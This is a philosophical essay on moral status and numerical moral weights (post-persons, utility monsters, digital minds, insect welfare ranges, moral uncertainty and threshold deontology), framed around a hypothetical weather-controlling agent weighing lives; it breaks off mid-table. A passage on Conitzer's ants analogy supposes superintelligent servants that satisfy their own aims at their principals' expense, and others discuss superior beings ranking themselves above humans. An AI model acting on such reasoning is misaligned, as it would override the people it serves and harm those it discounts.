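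The philosopher Allen Buchanan replied that making a person more rational would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher moral status". He holds that personhood is a threshold and that everyone above it has the same status, however far above it they are. People already differ greatly in how well they reason, and we do not conclude that sacrificing a good reasoner is harder to justify.

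Buchanan (2011), in *Still unconvinced, but still tentative*, argues from a Kantian idea of respect for beings that can respond to reasons. If a being has this capacity at all, we have to reason with it instead of manipulating it, we may coerce it only under certain conditions, and we can hold it responsible for what it does. Buchanan finds it difficult to see how having more of the capacity, even vastly more, could change anything of comparable importance.

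Thomas Douglas, who works on the ethics of enhancement, thinks that equality among humans leaves open whether superior beings would count for more. Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, uses Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. No improvement beyond a strong threshold changes moral status, while beyond a weak one, moderate improvements don't change it but larger ones might. Agar compares weak thresholds to a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. The intermediate students vary a good deal, but that doesn't mean there is no advanced class. Buchanan's evidence comes from differences among humans, who might all be in the intermediate class.

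This is a good objection, though it only shows that a higher status is possible. David DeGrazia goes further, arguing that anyone who accepts a threshold between animals and persons should accept another above persons, and that post-persons would be as justified in ranking themselves above us as we are in ranking ourselves above animals. Wilson (2012), in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, points out that this assumes Buchanan is wrong that all persons are equal. Buchanan objects that DeGrazia cannot say where the second threshold is. But thresholds are a problem for both of them. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* explains that it seems arbitrary to give one being a status and deny it to another that has very slightly less of the property that confers it, and a second threshold would need its own defense against this objection.

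McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about mere increases in capacities we already have. But he suggests that supra-persons might have a new capacity, just as our self-consciousness emerged from capacities our animal ancestors already had. They might experience other individuals' mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view. Or they might have free will in a strong sense that many philosophers think humans lack. But if free will is what raises a being above animals, and we don't have it, our own claim to stand above them is in doubt unless it rests on something else.

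Agar thinks we should not expect to describe the missing capacity, because anyone who properly understood a higher form of practical reasoning could reason that way. He relies on induction instead. Rocks have no claim on us, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. Agar thinks the levels are unlikely to stop with us, since practical reasoning can improve without limit. But this is an induction from only three cases, and rocks are a weak one. It also has no natural end. If it puts post-persons above us, it puts even more capable beings above them, and so on, so no being has full moral status.

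### What a higher status would permit

McMahan's numbers are about emergencies, in which one individual dies so that many others can live. Agar is more worried about "supreme opportunities", in which someone dies so that others can enjoy a large benefit. We forbid lethal medical experiments on people even when the benefits would be great, but we allow them on rhesus monkeys. One explanation is that people are capable of practical reason and monkeys are not. Post-persons would then not weaken our protection, because we would still be able to reason as well as before. Another explanation is that people have the highest status of everyone involved, in which case the mere existence of post-persons would weaken our protection.

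Agar prefers the explanation that depends on rank. He notes that we feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys to benefit people, so beings of higher status seem entitled to benefit at the expense of lower ones. But these cases fit the other explanation equally well, since carrots cannot feel and monkeys cannot reason. It would also be strange if the person in the valley lost her protection because somebody in a distant city had given birth to a post-person, since nothing about her would have changed.

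Agar concludes that it would be wrong to create post-persons, even if they always treated us as we deserved, because we would then deserve less. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, finds two gaps in this argument. First, Agar predicts that we would be worse off because animals are worse off for living alongside humans, but humans often mistreat animals, while Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us. Second, our losses might be worth it. Douglas imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add persons to a world that has only animals. The persons would make the animals' lives worse but would often have rich lives, and it isn't clear that creating them would be wrong.

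Fabiano (2024), in *Persons vs. supra-persons and the undermining of individual interests*, is less willing to assume that beings of higher status would behave well. Our treatment of animals shows that higher status does not by itself stop a being from doing wrongful harm.

### Having more at stake

DeGrazia tentatively favors a different account, the interests model, which gives all sentient beings the same moral status. On this view, we should normally save a human before a dog, but only because the human has more to lose. Shelly Kagan calls this general approach "unitarian" because it applies the same principles to animals and people. He thinks common sense is instead hierarchical, in that it counts animals but in a lesser way.

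A comparison in McMahan's *Suffering and Moral Status* (2021) supports Kagan. A cow could live contentedly for another ten years, while a person could live less contentedly for only one more week. The cow has more at stake, yet McMahan suspects most people would think it worse to kill the person without her consent.

On the interests model, whoever has more at stake in a conflict takes priority, whether or not they are the superior being. A superior being's mild headache matters no more than an equally bad headache of ours, and much less than one of our deaths. But some superior beings might have enormously more at stake than we do.

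Robert Nozick invented one to embarrass utilitarians. As Essential Scholars (2022) explains, his "utility monster" gets far more happiness out of any sacrifice than the victims lose. Suppose the monster lives in one of the cities, and an hour of electricity is worth as much to it as a million hours of ordinary life. The person in the valley has about 350,000 hours left. Even if both have a weight of 1, the sum favors killing her:

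$$V=1{,}000{,}000-350{,}000=650{,}000$$

The same calculation would favor killing someone else for the next hour.

Refusing to add up harms across people doesn't defeat the monster's claim. The monster is a single individual with more at stake than anyone it displaces, so a rule that favors the largest individual claim would favor the monster. Giving extra weight to the worse off weakens the monster's claim if it is already happy, but strengthens the claim if the monster is in agony and the electricity relieves that agony. Nojoumian's upper bound on the moral weight of a benefit to one person would limit the claim in either case, as would a constraint against killing.

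Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe a less far-fetched version of the monster: "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that would get far more well-being than humans from the same resources, perhaps because they run faster or never tire of a pleasure. If such minds ran 1,000 times as fast as ours, 350 of them would together lose as much experience in an hour's blackout as the person in the valley has left, unless they could resume where they stopped. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which these minds get most of the resources and humans keep a small share, which could still make them very well off in a much richer world. They distinguish super-beneficiaries from "super-patients", whose interests would matter more because they have a higher moral status.

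DeGrazia sees an advantage in the interests model because it does not give enhanced beings a higher status than ours. Douglas replies that this is not much comfort if we would owe them more anyway. He adds that our wish not to rank below anyone is self-interested and is not evidence of who ranks where. A superior being's belief that it outranks us is suspect for the same reason.

### Three routes to superhuman standing

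In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel describes three ways a being might matter more than a human. It might have much more of something that already matters, have a capacity that we lack, or be impossible to count as one individual.

A superior being might count for more because it has more of the qualities that matter in us, such as greater pleasure and pain, better reasoning, or richer friendship, work and play. But Schwitzgebel notes that we don't give more consideration to people who feel more joy and suffering than others, or to people who are especially rational. A superhuman being might therefore be only our equal, however great its advantage. He sees two ways it could still count for more. It might have so much more of these qualities that it differs from us in kind, or it might have equal status but get more weight in practice, as when utilitarians put humans before mice.

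The obstacle seems more serious for the claim that superior beings have a higher status than for the claim that they have more at stake. A nurse with one dose of painkiller will give it to the patient in greater pain, and this doesn't imply that this patient matters more than the others.

A superior being might count for more than we do if it has a morally relevant capacity that we lack. Sea turtles can feel pleasure and pain but cannot follow ethical norms, and we can do both. Another being might also have a property, which Schwitzgebel calls Z, that we cannot imagine, just as a turtle cannot understand cryptocurrency. Someone who thinks that moral standing depends on only one thing, such as pleasure, can dismiss Z, but if it depends on several things, we have no clear reason to believe that humans have them all.

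We could not tell whether a being had Z. Agar thinks we should defer to sincere beings with better minds, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999 recurring equals 1. But the mathematicians gain nothing if he believes them, while a being that says its Z entitles it to our valley has a great deal to gain, and may be sincerely mistaken.

It can also be unclear how many beings there are to count. Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again, as some future artificial minds might. He suspects there may be no determinate answer to how many people it equals. Suppose such a being lives in the valley in version B, splits into 3,000 copies when it sees the storm turning, and plans to merge again by morning. If each copy counts as a person, the agent must let 2,000 people in the cities die. The being could then protect itself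 by multiplying, which is a reason not to simply count the copies. But if the copies would go on to lead separate lives, it seems wrong to count them all as one.

### Whether equal pain matters equally

People who think it less serious to kill an animal than a person are often reluctant to say that an animal's pain matters less. McMahan notes that researchers may kill their animals when an experiment is over but must not make them suffer unnecessarily. Peter Singer says that "pain is pain", and DeGrazia asks how intelligence could affect how much a given amount of pain matters.

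Both sides can accept that the same injury can be worse for one being than for another. For example, pain can keep a person from her work and her friends, but a creature that has neither does not suffer that loss. The two sides disagree about pains that are equally bad for the beings that feel them.

McMahan considers what he calls "unconnected individuals", which feel pleasure and pain but have no memories, desires, hopes or fears, so nothing in their minds links them to their own past or future. If one of them vanished and an exact duplicate had its pleasant experiences instead, it would make no difference. He concludes that an unconnected individual's pain matters, although the individual does not matter in itself. A person does matter in herself, which gives us a further reason to spare her pain. Suppose the unconnected individual's pain has a badness of 100 and the person's has a badness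 of 90. If the person's status doubles the strength of our reason to help her, that reason has a strength of 180 against 100, and we should help her even though her pain is less bad.

Kagan also treats status as a multiplier, but he sets it at 1 for persons and at a fraction for animals. If an animal has half a person's status, a pain of 10 makes the outcome worse by only 5. McMahan would rather start at 1 for beings with no status and go up, so that no pain counts for less than its actual badness. The choice of starting point doesn't affect whom we should help when two beings are in pain, because only the ratio of their multipliers matters. A supra-person at 4 would have the same advantage over a person at 2 as Kagan's person has over the animal.

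Unconnected individuals are a good example of how status could affect the importance of pain, but we can't infer much from them about how a superior being should regard us. Their pain seems to matter less because each of them is little more than a place where pain occurs. A human being is much more than that, however advanced the observer. McMahan admits that discounting the equal pain of a cow is less intuitive, and it should be even harder to discount ours.

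Even a generous multiplier might change less than one would expect. If everyone in the cities counted the same as the person in the valley, an hour without electricity would outweigh her death if it were worse for each of them than losing about two minutes of life. If they counted twice as much as she does, the threshold would fall to about one minute. Whether such harms add up at all matters far more to her than that difference, even if someone could measure the multiplier.

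### From greater power to greater weight

None of these arguments treats power itself as a reason to count for more. *Weak transhumanism* finds no basis for arguing that an enhancement that lets someone run at 100 miles an hour would change their moral status. On the interests model, a government has no stake of its own in the storm, however powerful it is, because it does not feel anything. A utility monster could be completely helpless and still count for more.

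Power might still be evidence of something that matters. An agent that forecasts perfectly and sees thousands of options may well be a better practical reasoner than we are. But its reasoning raises its status only if Buchanan is wrong about the threshold and the agent is far enough above us to cross a higher one. Causal reach and immunity from retaliation are not good evidence of a superior mind, since a child who controlled the weather would have both. A creator may have special claims over its creatures, but those claims would come from having made the creatures, not from being stronger.

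Superior ability is a better reason to give a being more authority than to give its interests more weight. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* discusses the idea that beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might have a right to set up political institutions too complex for us to take part in, just as adults keep children from voting. Perhaps they would have that right, but adults who keep children from voting do not conclude that a child's death matters less than an adult's.

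A powerful being might ask us to prove that we count for anything. In *Constraints and Animals*, Nozick says that it is difficult to prove that animals count for something, and that it is also difficult to prove that people do. The powerful being would probably have the same difficulty proving that it counts.

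## Whether the weights can be put into numbers

Anyone who adds up harms to different kinds of beings needs a number for each kind, even someone who thinks rank should not matter. If a billion insects share the valley with the one person, an agent that counts an insect's pain the same as hers still has to know how much pain an insect can feel.

### Counting neurons

The simplest method compares brains. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) notes that humans have about 2,875 times as many neurons in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as mice do. If a being's significance weight is proportional to its number of cortical neurons, a mouse's weight is about 0.00035 times a human's.

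Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, lists some advantages of weighting animals by neuron count: we can in principle measure the counts, they correlate to some extent with abilities that plausibly matter morally, and using them is better than ignoring animals. But Brobin (2026) points out in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* that many neurons may do work unrelated to feeling, such as arithmetic. Neurons also differ in size, firing rate and number of connections.

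Nor does a neuron count tell us that weight should be proportional to it. It might grow more slowly or more quickly, according to some exponent $k$:

$$w=\left(\frac{\text{animal's neurons}}{\text{human's neurons}}\right)^k$$

In a comment on Brobin's post, Vasco Grilo says he considers best guesses between 0 and 2 reasonable for the exponent. For an insect with a millionth as many neurons as a human, an exponent of 0 gives a weight of 1, an exponent of one half gives 10<sup>−3</sup>, an exponent of 1 gives 10<sup>−6</sup>, and an exponent of 2 gives 10<sup>−12</sup>. A more careful count of the insect's neurons would barely narrow this range.

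### Welfare ranges

The research organization Rethink Priorities used a more elaborate method to estimate the "welfare ranges" of 11 farmed species. An individual's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states it can be in. Rethink Priorities assumed that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect welfare, a view called hedonism, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them. Under these assumptions, one animal's welfare range can exceed another's only if its pleasures or pains can be more intense.

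Nobody can measure that intensity directly, so the researchers started from theories about what pleasure and pain are for. These feelings may signal how good or bad something is for an animal, let it compare different options on a single scale, or help it learn. The researchers used each theory to identify traits that might go with more intense feeling, such as complex decision-making or a rich emotional life. They searched the scientific literature for evidence of more than 100 such traits, scored most of them as present or absent, and combined the results in several models. They then adjusted for the chance that some animals experience more moments per second than we do, and for the chance that an animal feels nothing.

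| Species | Median estimate | Interval (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

A human's range is 1, and the chicken's median is 0.332. These numbers compare how intense a human's and a chicken's experiences can be at a given moment, so they don't mean that three chickens are worth one person. Capacity for welfare also depends on lifespan, so an animal with a range of 0.5 that lives for 10 years has a sixteenth of the capacity of a human who lives for 80.

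Rethink Priorities gives a simplified example of how to use a welfare range. Suppose a human's welfare can run from −50 to 50 and a chicken's from −5 to 5. A cage keeps the chicken at −2.5, and a cage-free barn would raise it to −1.25. That gain of 1.25 is 2.5% of the distance from 0 to the human maximum of 50, so keeping 40 chickens in the barn instead of the cage for a year does as much good as giving one person an extra year of healthy life. If the chicken's welfare ran from −9 to 1, the range would still be 10, but moving the chicken from half the worst possible welfare to a quarter of it would be a gain of 2.25, almost twice as much.

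The intervals are wide. The upper bound for chickens is more than 400 times the lower bound. Some of the rankings are also odd. Rethink Priorities finds it implausible that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon, but it kept the result because it knew of no non-arbitrary way to adjust the scores. Scientists have also studied some species far more than others. Rethink Priorities reports that the gaps in research are worse for most invertebrates than for land vertebrates, and that many of the least-studied traits are emotional ones.

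Brobin objects to scoring traits as present or absent. Shrimp and bonobos are both "social", but bonobos probably have much more complex social lives. He also thinks a list of 5,000 traits would favor sophisticated animals more than a short list does, because such animals probably have many more narrow abilities. *Two critiques of Rethink Priorities’ Moral Weights project* points out that 14 bees equal one human on these figures. It argues that the traits all rest on the same assumption that behavior predicts the intensity of experience, even when the behavior comes from a brain with a thousandth as many neurons. If that assumption is wrong, agreement among thirty traits does not support the figures.

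Bob Fischer, who led the work, accepts most of this. In his reply to Brobin, he calls the models "toy models" and says he has never taken the precise numbers very seriously. He adds that correcting the models with better data would raise the estimates for fish and flies, while finer scoring would lower others. But in *New Open Access Book* he defends the claim that many farmed animals can probably have pains that "aren't that much less intense" than ours.

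Much of the support for that claim comes from Fischer's assumption that species are similar unless someone can justify a difference. Grilo finds that neuron count raised to a power of about 0.19 fits the project's published ranges well, so a millionfold drop in neurons lowers the weight only about thirteenfold. Someone who starts by assuming that animals with tiny brains feel very little will not find much in the data to change their mind. The welfare ranges are a reasonable way to avoid ignoring animals, but they are not measurements that a powerful agent could safely use in a calculation.

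### A billion insects

Suppose the weather agent can divert a storm in a way that harms 10<sup>9</sup> insects by one unit each and gives humans 10,000 units of benefit. If $w$ is an insect's significance weight, the total is

$$V=10{,}000-10^9w$$

The agent should divert the storm only if the weight is below 10<sup>−5</sup>. The harm is 1,000 at a weight of 10<sup>−6</sup> and 1,000,000 at 10<sup>−3</sup>, so the choice between these two weights changes what the agent should do. Both are well within the range of reasonable guesses, since a brain a millionth the size of ours gets a weight of 10<sup>−6</sup> with an exponent of 1 and 10<sup>−3</sup> with an exponent of one half.

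Someone who steps on an anthill and hurts a thousand ants doesn't need to settle this, because the harm is either a thousandth of a unit or one unit. For the weather agent, raising the weight by 0.00001 adds 10,000 units of harm, enough to cancel the whole benefit. Earth has quintillions of insects and other small animals. If an agent's acts affected 10<sup>18</sup> of them by one unit each, an error of one millionth in their weight would shift the total by a trillion units, which is more than 100 units for every human alive.

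An error in the weight is the same for every insect, so it doesn't cancel out. Large numbers usually make estimates more reliable because separate errors cancel. If the agent misjudged each of the billion insects separately, by 0.00001 too much or too little at random, the errors would typically add up to about a third of a unit. An error in the weight also recurs in every later decision that uses that weight.

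### The two-envelope problem

An agent that can't decide between the two weights might give each a probability of one half and take the average. The average weight is 0.0005005, so the expected harm to the insects is 500,500 human units, and the agent should leave the storm alone.

The agent could just as well have calculated in insect units. One human unit is worth either 1,000,000 insect units or 1,000, so on average it is worth 500,500. The humans' 10,000 units then come to about 5 billion insect units. The harm to the insects is 1 billion, or only about 2,000 human units at this rate. The agent should therefore divert the storm, which reverses the earlier verdict even though the two weights and their odds are the same.

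The problem takes its name from an old puzzle about two envelopes, one of which holds twice as much money as the other. The one you don't hold always seems to be worth 1.25 times as much on average, so you should always want to switch. In Reducing Suffering's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, Brian Tomasik applies the puzzle to a choice between sparing one human or two elephants from pain. An elephant might count as much as a human, or a quarter as much because it has about a quarter of the neurons (on an outdated estimate). If these two possibilities are equally likely, each choice looks 1.25 times as good as the other.

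Averages of ratios are skewed upward, because a ratio can rise to 1,000 but can't fall below zero. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* gives an example in which option B has a 25% chance of being 1,000 times as good as option A, a 25% chance of being a thousandth as good, and a 50% chance of being equal. On average B is 250.5 times as good as A, although the expected difference between them is zero. The same skew affects the welfare ranges. *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* defends them by saying that even a 20% credence that animals have ranges of zero would not cut the estimates tenfold. That is true of almost any average in human units, because a small chance of zero barely lowers the average, while a small chance of a large weight can raise it a lot.

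Tomasik thinks the problem can be solved when the uncertainty is about facts. Suppose we care only about how fast certain neurons fire, and we have measured this in humans but not in elephants. Then we have a fixed unit and can calculate the expected gain or loss from switching without contradiction. But if we are unsure how much such firing matters morally, we are comparing two moral theories, and multiplying every value in a theory by 1,000 doesn't change how it ranks the options. If we do that to the theory that favors the human, the expected values favor the human by 500.5 to 251. Without the multiplication, they favor the elephants by 1.25 to 1. Tomasik finds no correct scale for comparing the theories.

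### Ways of fixing the unit

One remedy is to keep the human unit, because we know our own pain directly and are guessing about everyone else's. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* observes that this tends to favor other animals more than fixing the value of animal welfare would. More generally, it advises stating which value we are holding fixed, and preferably justifying the choice. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* argues that Tomasik's concerns do not apply to Rethink Priorities' method. This seems right to the extent that the method estimates how intense an animal's pain is, which is a fact about the animal. But it doesn't help someone who knows exactly how an insect feels and is still unsure how much that matters.

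A commenter on that post points out a strange consequence of the remedy. A human who is unsure about an alien's welfare will conclude that the alien is worth more in expectation, and an alien who reasons the same way will conclude that the human is worth more. A powerful agent that held the value of its own pains fixed would therefore tend to be generous to us because it was unsure about ours, but it is hard to see why our importance should grow with the agent's ignorance. Perhaps the two conclusions don't conflict, because each side has evidence about itself that the other lacks. But then no one is in a position to say which side should decide about the storm.

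Tomasik prefers to imagine a parliament in which each faction uses a different weight and the factions bargain over how to spend his resources. This works better for a budget, which he can split, than for a single storm, which the agent either diverts or doesn't. An agent that faces many storms could let the factions trade, so that the one that cares more about insects gives way when few are at risk and prevails when billions are.

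The agent could also take the geometric mean of the two weights (the square root of their product), which gives the same answer in either unit. In the example, the harm comes to about 31,600 human units, so the agent would save the insects. But avoiding contradiction is not much evidence that a method gives insects the right weight.

### Outnumbered by bugs

Even with agreed weights, adding up welfare can favor vast numbers of beings that each have very little of it. Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" is that a very large population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023) extends the problem to other species. If 10<sup>10</sup> humans have 100 units of pleasure each and 10<sup>18</sup> ants have a hundred-thousandth of a unit each, the ants have ten times as much pleasure in total. All else equal, a utilitarian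 who could create only one of these populations would have to choose the ants.

Weighting beings by neuron count doesn't guarantee that humans collectively get the most weight. Sebo cites an estimate of 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> neurons on Earth, most of them in small land arthropods, fish and nematodes, which are microscopic worms with about 300 neurons each. Humans have about 85 billion neurons each, but all living humans together have less than 1% of the total.

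"Pascal's bugging" is Sebo's name for a related problem about creatures that probably feel nothing. It adapts Yudkowsky's "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for your money and promises a larger and larger return. If the promised return grows faster than your doubts, the gamble eventually has a positive expected value and you should hand over the money. Suppose there are 10<sup>24</sup> microbes for every mammal, each with a one-in-10-billion chance of being sentient and, if it is, a ten-billionth of a mammal's welfare. The microbes then have 10,000 times as much expected welfare as the mammals. This calculation involves no two-envelope problem, because it holds fixed how much a given amount of welfare matters.

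An agent could refuse to consider extremely small probabilities, but that would not justify ignoring insects. Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for putting the chance that the invertebrates it studied are sentient below 1%.

Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept both conclusions in theory, though they may avoid some of the consequences in practice. We know much more about improving human lives than insect lives, and our survival may determine how well all later beings fare. But these reasons apply to beings like us, and Sebo notes that the case for putting insects first gets stronger as our knowledge and power increase. An agent that understood insects and controlled the weather could hardly claim not to know how to help them.

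### Weights in theories that do not add

Some theories rank outcomes by something other than total welfare. Average utilitarianism, for example, uses the average welfare of everyone who ever exists. In such a theory, a significance weight also affects the number of beings that welfare is averaged over.

Tarsney and Thomas consider 10 billion people who each have a welfare of 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. If nobody else exists, average utilitarianism prefers to help the existing people, however many new ones we could create. But on a conservative estimate, 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and their short lives may have had an average welfare close to zero. If so, counting them makes average utilitarianism rank the two options much as total utilitarianism would, by how much welfare each adds. It would then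 prefer creating 100 billion new people to helping the existing ones.

An average utilitarian might resist by counting each mouse as a small fraction of an individual. Tarsney and Thomas reply that any plausible principle for doing this would probably also count some humans as less than one. The discount also wouldn't change the result. Weighting mammals by cortical neurons, and treating them all as mice, cuts the background to about 2.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> if they are also weighted by lifespan, and to about 2.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> if they are not. Even the smaller figure is more than a thousand times the number of people alive today. With that smaller background, creating the 100 billion people gives an average of about 0.007, while helping the existing ones gives about 0.0009.

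### Averaging over moral theories

An agent may also be unsure which moral theory is right. A popular proposal is to score each act by every theory, weight the scores by the agent's credence in each theory, and choose the act with the best average. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a firefighting robot to show how this can go wrong. One person has collapsed in a burning room behind the right door. Four people may be behind the left door, but there is a 50% chance that they have already got out. The robot has time for only one room.

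| | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Average with 99% and 1% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot is 99% confident in the utilitarian theory, under which the left room is better, but it goes right because the other theory's numbers are much larger. Szabo and colleagues call this fanaticism. The same problem arises with the billion insects. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that an insect counts as much as a human, that alone adds 10 million units to the expected harm, a thousand times the benefit to the humans.

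Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives. The agent can discard a fixed share of its credence at each extreme and average the rest, which limits fanaticism, or it can go by the median score, which they prove avoids fanaticism entirely. A robot with 99% credence in the utilitarian theory goes left if it uses the median. But the median doesn't reflect how much is at stake under the theories that hold a minority of the credence. An agent with 51% credence in a weight of 10<sup>−6</sup> and 49% in a weight of 1 would divert the storm, even though the harm is 100,000 times the benefit if the weight is 1. Both alternatives also assume that the theories' scores share a scale, which Tomasik rejects.

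### Humans aligned with ants

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent knows what would happen to the weaker beings and only has to decide how much it matters. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a deeper problem, that the weaker side's concepts may not cover what is at stake. He asks whether people could usefully instruct a superintelligent AI. Nobody can give an example of an option that humans can't conceive of, so in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. He tells the story through their human servants' memoirs.

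In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters. When the ants start dying of a disease, the humans carry on with their tasks, because nothing in their instructions covers disease and they have never studied it.

The humans in the second memoir have more freedom, and killing anteaters gives them deep satisfaction. They therefore breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, release them beside the colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans spear it, which saddens them, but the arrangement gives them the most satisfaction on average. If the ants could understand it, they would think it worse than having no humans, but they have no concept of an anteater farm, so they could not have forbidden it in advance and cannot complain about it now.

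The next three memoirs describe restrictions that might prevent the farms, and in each of them a fungus destroys many colonies. In one, the humans may study whatever they like but go on doing the same tasks, so they identify the fungus and do nothing about it. In another, they may only give the ants information. They tell the ants where food and predators are but can't explain infection. In the third, they may act on what they know, but only in ways the ants would recognize, so they steer infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal.

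Conitzer then considers giving the humans almost complete freedom as long as they leave the ants' way of life alone. The humans fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy, all to protect ant hills on Earth that they may never alter. The ants might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills, but the rule forbids it.

In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans do. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand such options would no longer be the same ants.

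The Council might give up and simply maximize the ants' pleasure minus their pain. Conitzer says this would reflect the Council's own view of what is good for ants more than anything the ants want. A welfare range has the same problem, because it leaves out whatever an animal might care about apart from how it feels. This matters less when the harm is pain, since a painful infection hurts an ant even if the ant has no concept of infection. But the person in the valley may mind losing her home, or being moved about for her own good, far more than the unpleasant feelings involved. An agent that measured only those feelings could give her the right significance weight but multiply it by too low an estimate of the harm.

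Her values may not fit on a single scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single utility number can miss both what people value and the possibility that some of their values have no common measure. It suggests representations that can leave some options unranked. Similarly, an agent that treated the insects' weight as anything from 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−3</sup>, without averaging, could not rank its two options for dealing with the storm.

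Conitzer finds no completely satisfactory way to align humans with ants. He thinks a lot depends on whether there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a vastly superior mind is more likely than we are to discover them, so we might feel more comfortable leaving matters to it than if there are none. He also allows that the gap between a superior mind and us might be much smaller than the gap between us and ants, and that we could then, with effort and help, still have a useful say in its decisions. Ants could never have a useful say in ours, so an agent in the position of Conitzer's humans would have to decide what it may do to them without their help, perhaps by accepting absolute limits that don't depend on getting the weights right.

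## When the stakes override a prohibition on harming

Absolutists hold that certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever good would come of them. The Pauline Principle, that one should not do evil so that good may come of it, is an old form of this idea. An agent that accepts it can refuse to kill the person in the valley without knowing how many insects equal a human or how much a superior being's pleasure counts. But the agent may also have to let any number of others die.

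### Absolute limits and thresholds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the stock objection, in which a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person. Many philosophers think a theory that forbids the torture must be wrong. Immanuel Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", would presumably have accepted the result. Elizabeth Anscombe thought a truly moral person would not even consider the torture, and Bernard Williams thought such situations lie beyond morality, so that we just act. Neither Anscombe's answer nor Williams's would help the weather agent much. Most people never come across a hidden bomb, but an agent that runs a continent's weather would have to choose between one life and thousands every storm season, so it would need a policy.

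Threshold deontologists keep the prohibition on harming but treat it as a threshold constraint, which Rawling's *Deontology* defines as a ban on a kind of act that holds only up to a certain threshold. If the threshold for torture lies somewhere between two lives and a thousand, an agent may not torture someone to save two people but may do so to save a thousand. Defenders usually set the threshold high enough that they agree with absolutists in almost every ordinary case.

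The threshold can be a fixed number of people saved or a ratio of people saved to people killed. If an act saves $S$ people and kills $K$, the two rules permit it when

$$S\ge T\quad\text{(fixed)}\qquad\qquad \frac{S}{K}\ge R\quad\text{(ratio)}$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general "sliding scale", on which the threshold rises with the gravity of the wrong. For example, it takes more to justify stepping on a baby than stepping on a snail. If killing ten people is ten times as grave as killing one, the sliding scale works like a ratio.

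A fixed threshold has odd results. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives saved, and only consequences matter from there on. The agent may not kill one person to save 999, but it may kill 999 to save 1,000. Requiring a minimum ratio of lives saved to lives ended avoids this, though it seems too strict when the numbers are enormous. At 1,000 to 1, an agent could not kill 10 million people to save the other 8 billion, because it would have to save 10 billion. Still, ordinary moral judgment seems closer to a ratio. When psychologists varied the numbers in such cases, people responded to the ratio, not the difference, between lives saved and lives ended.

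### Whether every threshold is arbitrary

One objection to thresholds is that any particular number, such as 1,000 lives, is arbitrary. Larry Alexander's version of this objection is especially awkward for a powerful agent. If the threshold is 1,000 and 999 people are in danger, the agent could endanger one more person and then kill someone to save them all. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 has the same problem. The weather agent could easily reach either threshold by widening the storm's path. The natural answer is that people whom the agent endangered for this purpose don't count towards the threshold. That seems right, but then the agent can't apply the threshold just by counting lives.

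Defenders can reply that a threshold can exist even if its exact location is vague. Three stones don't make a heap and a million do, though nobody can say how many it takes. But the agent has to act on some number, and this reply doesn't supply one. The agent could instead look for the threshold by asking people for their considered judgments, which would at least produce a number. But if it asked everyone on the continent, nearly all of them would live in the cities, and their stake in the outcome could bias their answers.

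Absolutists can't fairly object that the threshold for overriding a prohibition is arbitrary, because their own prohibitions also depend on trivial differences, as McMahan pointed out about torture. They too need a line between acceptable and unacceptable risks of killing, and that line looks just as arbitrary.

Another worry is that threshold deontology collapses into consequentialism. A ratio threshold permits an act exactly when $S-RK$ is at least zero, so it gives the same verdicts as a consequentialism in which each death the agent causes counts $R$ times as much as a death it prevents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Amartya Sen with an argument of this kind. It is unclear how serious this objection is, because two people can agree about every case but disagree about why. The threshold deontologist gives extra weight to the agent's own killings because the victim has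 a claim against being killed.

### Ten storms in one season

The choice between the two kinds of threshold matters most for an agent that acts repeatedly. Suppose ten storms approach the cities in one season. Each storm would kill 200 people, and the agent can stop it only by killing one person, a different person each time.

| | People saved | People killed | Permitted if 1,000 must be saved? | Permitted at 500 to 1? | Permitted at 100 to 1? |
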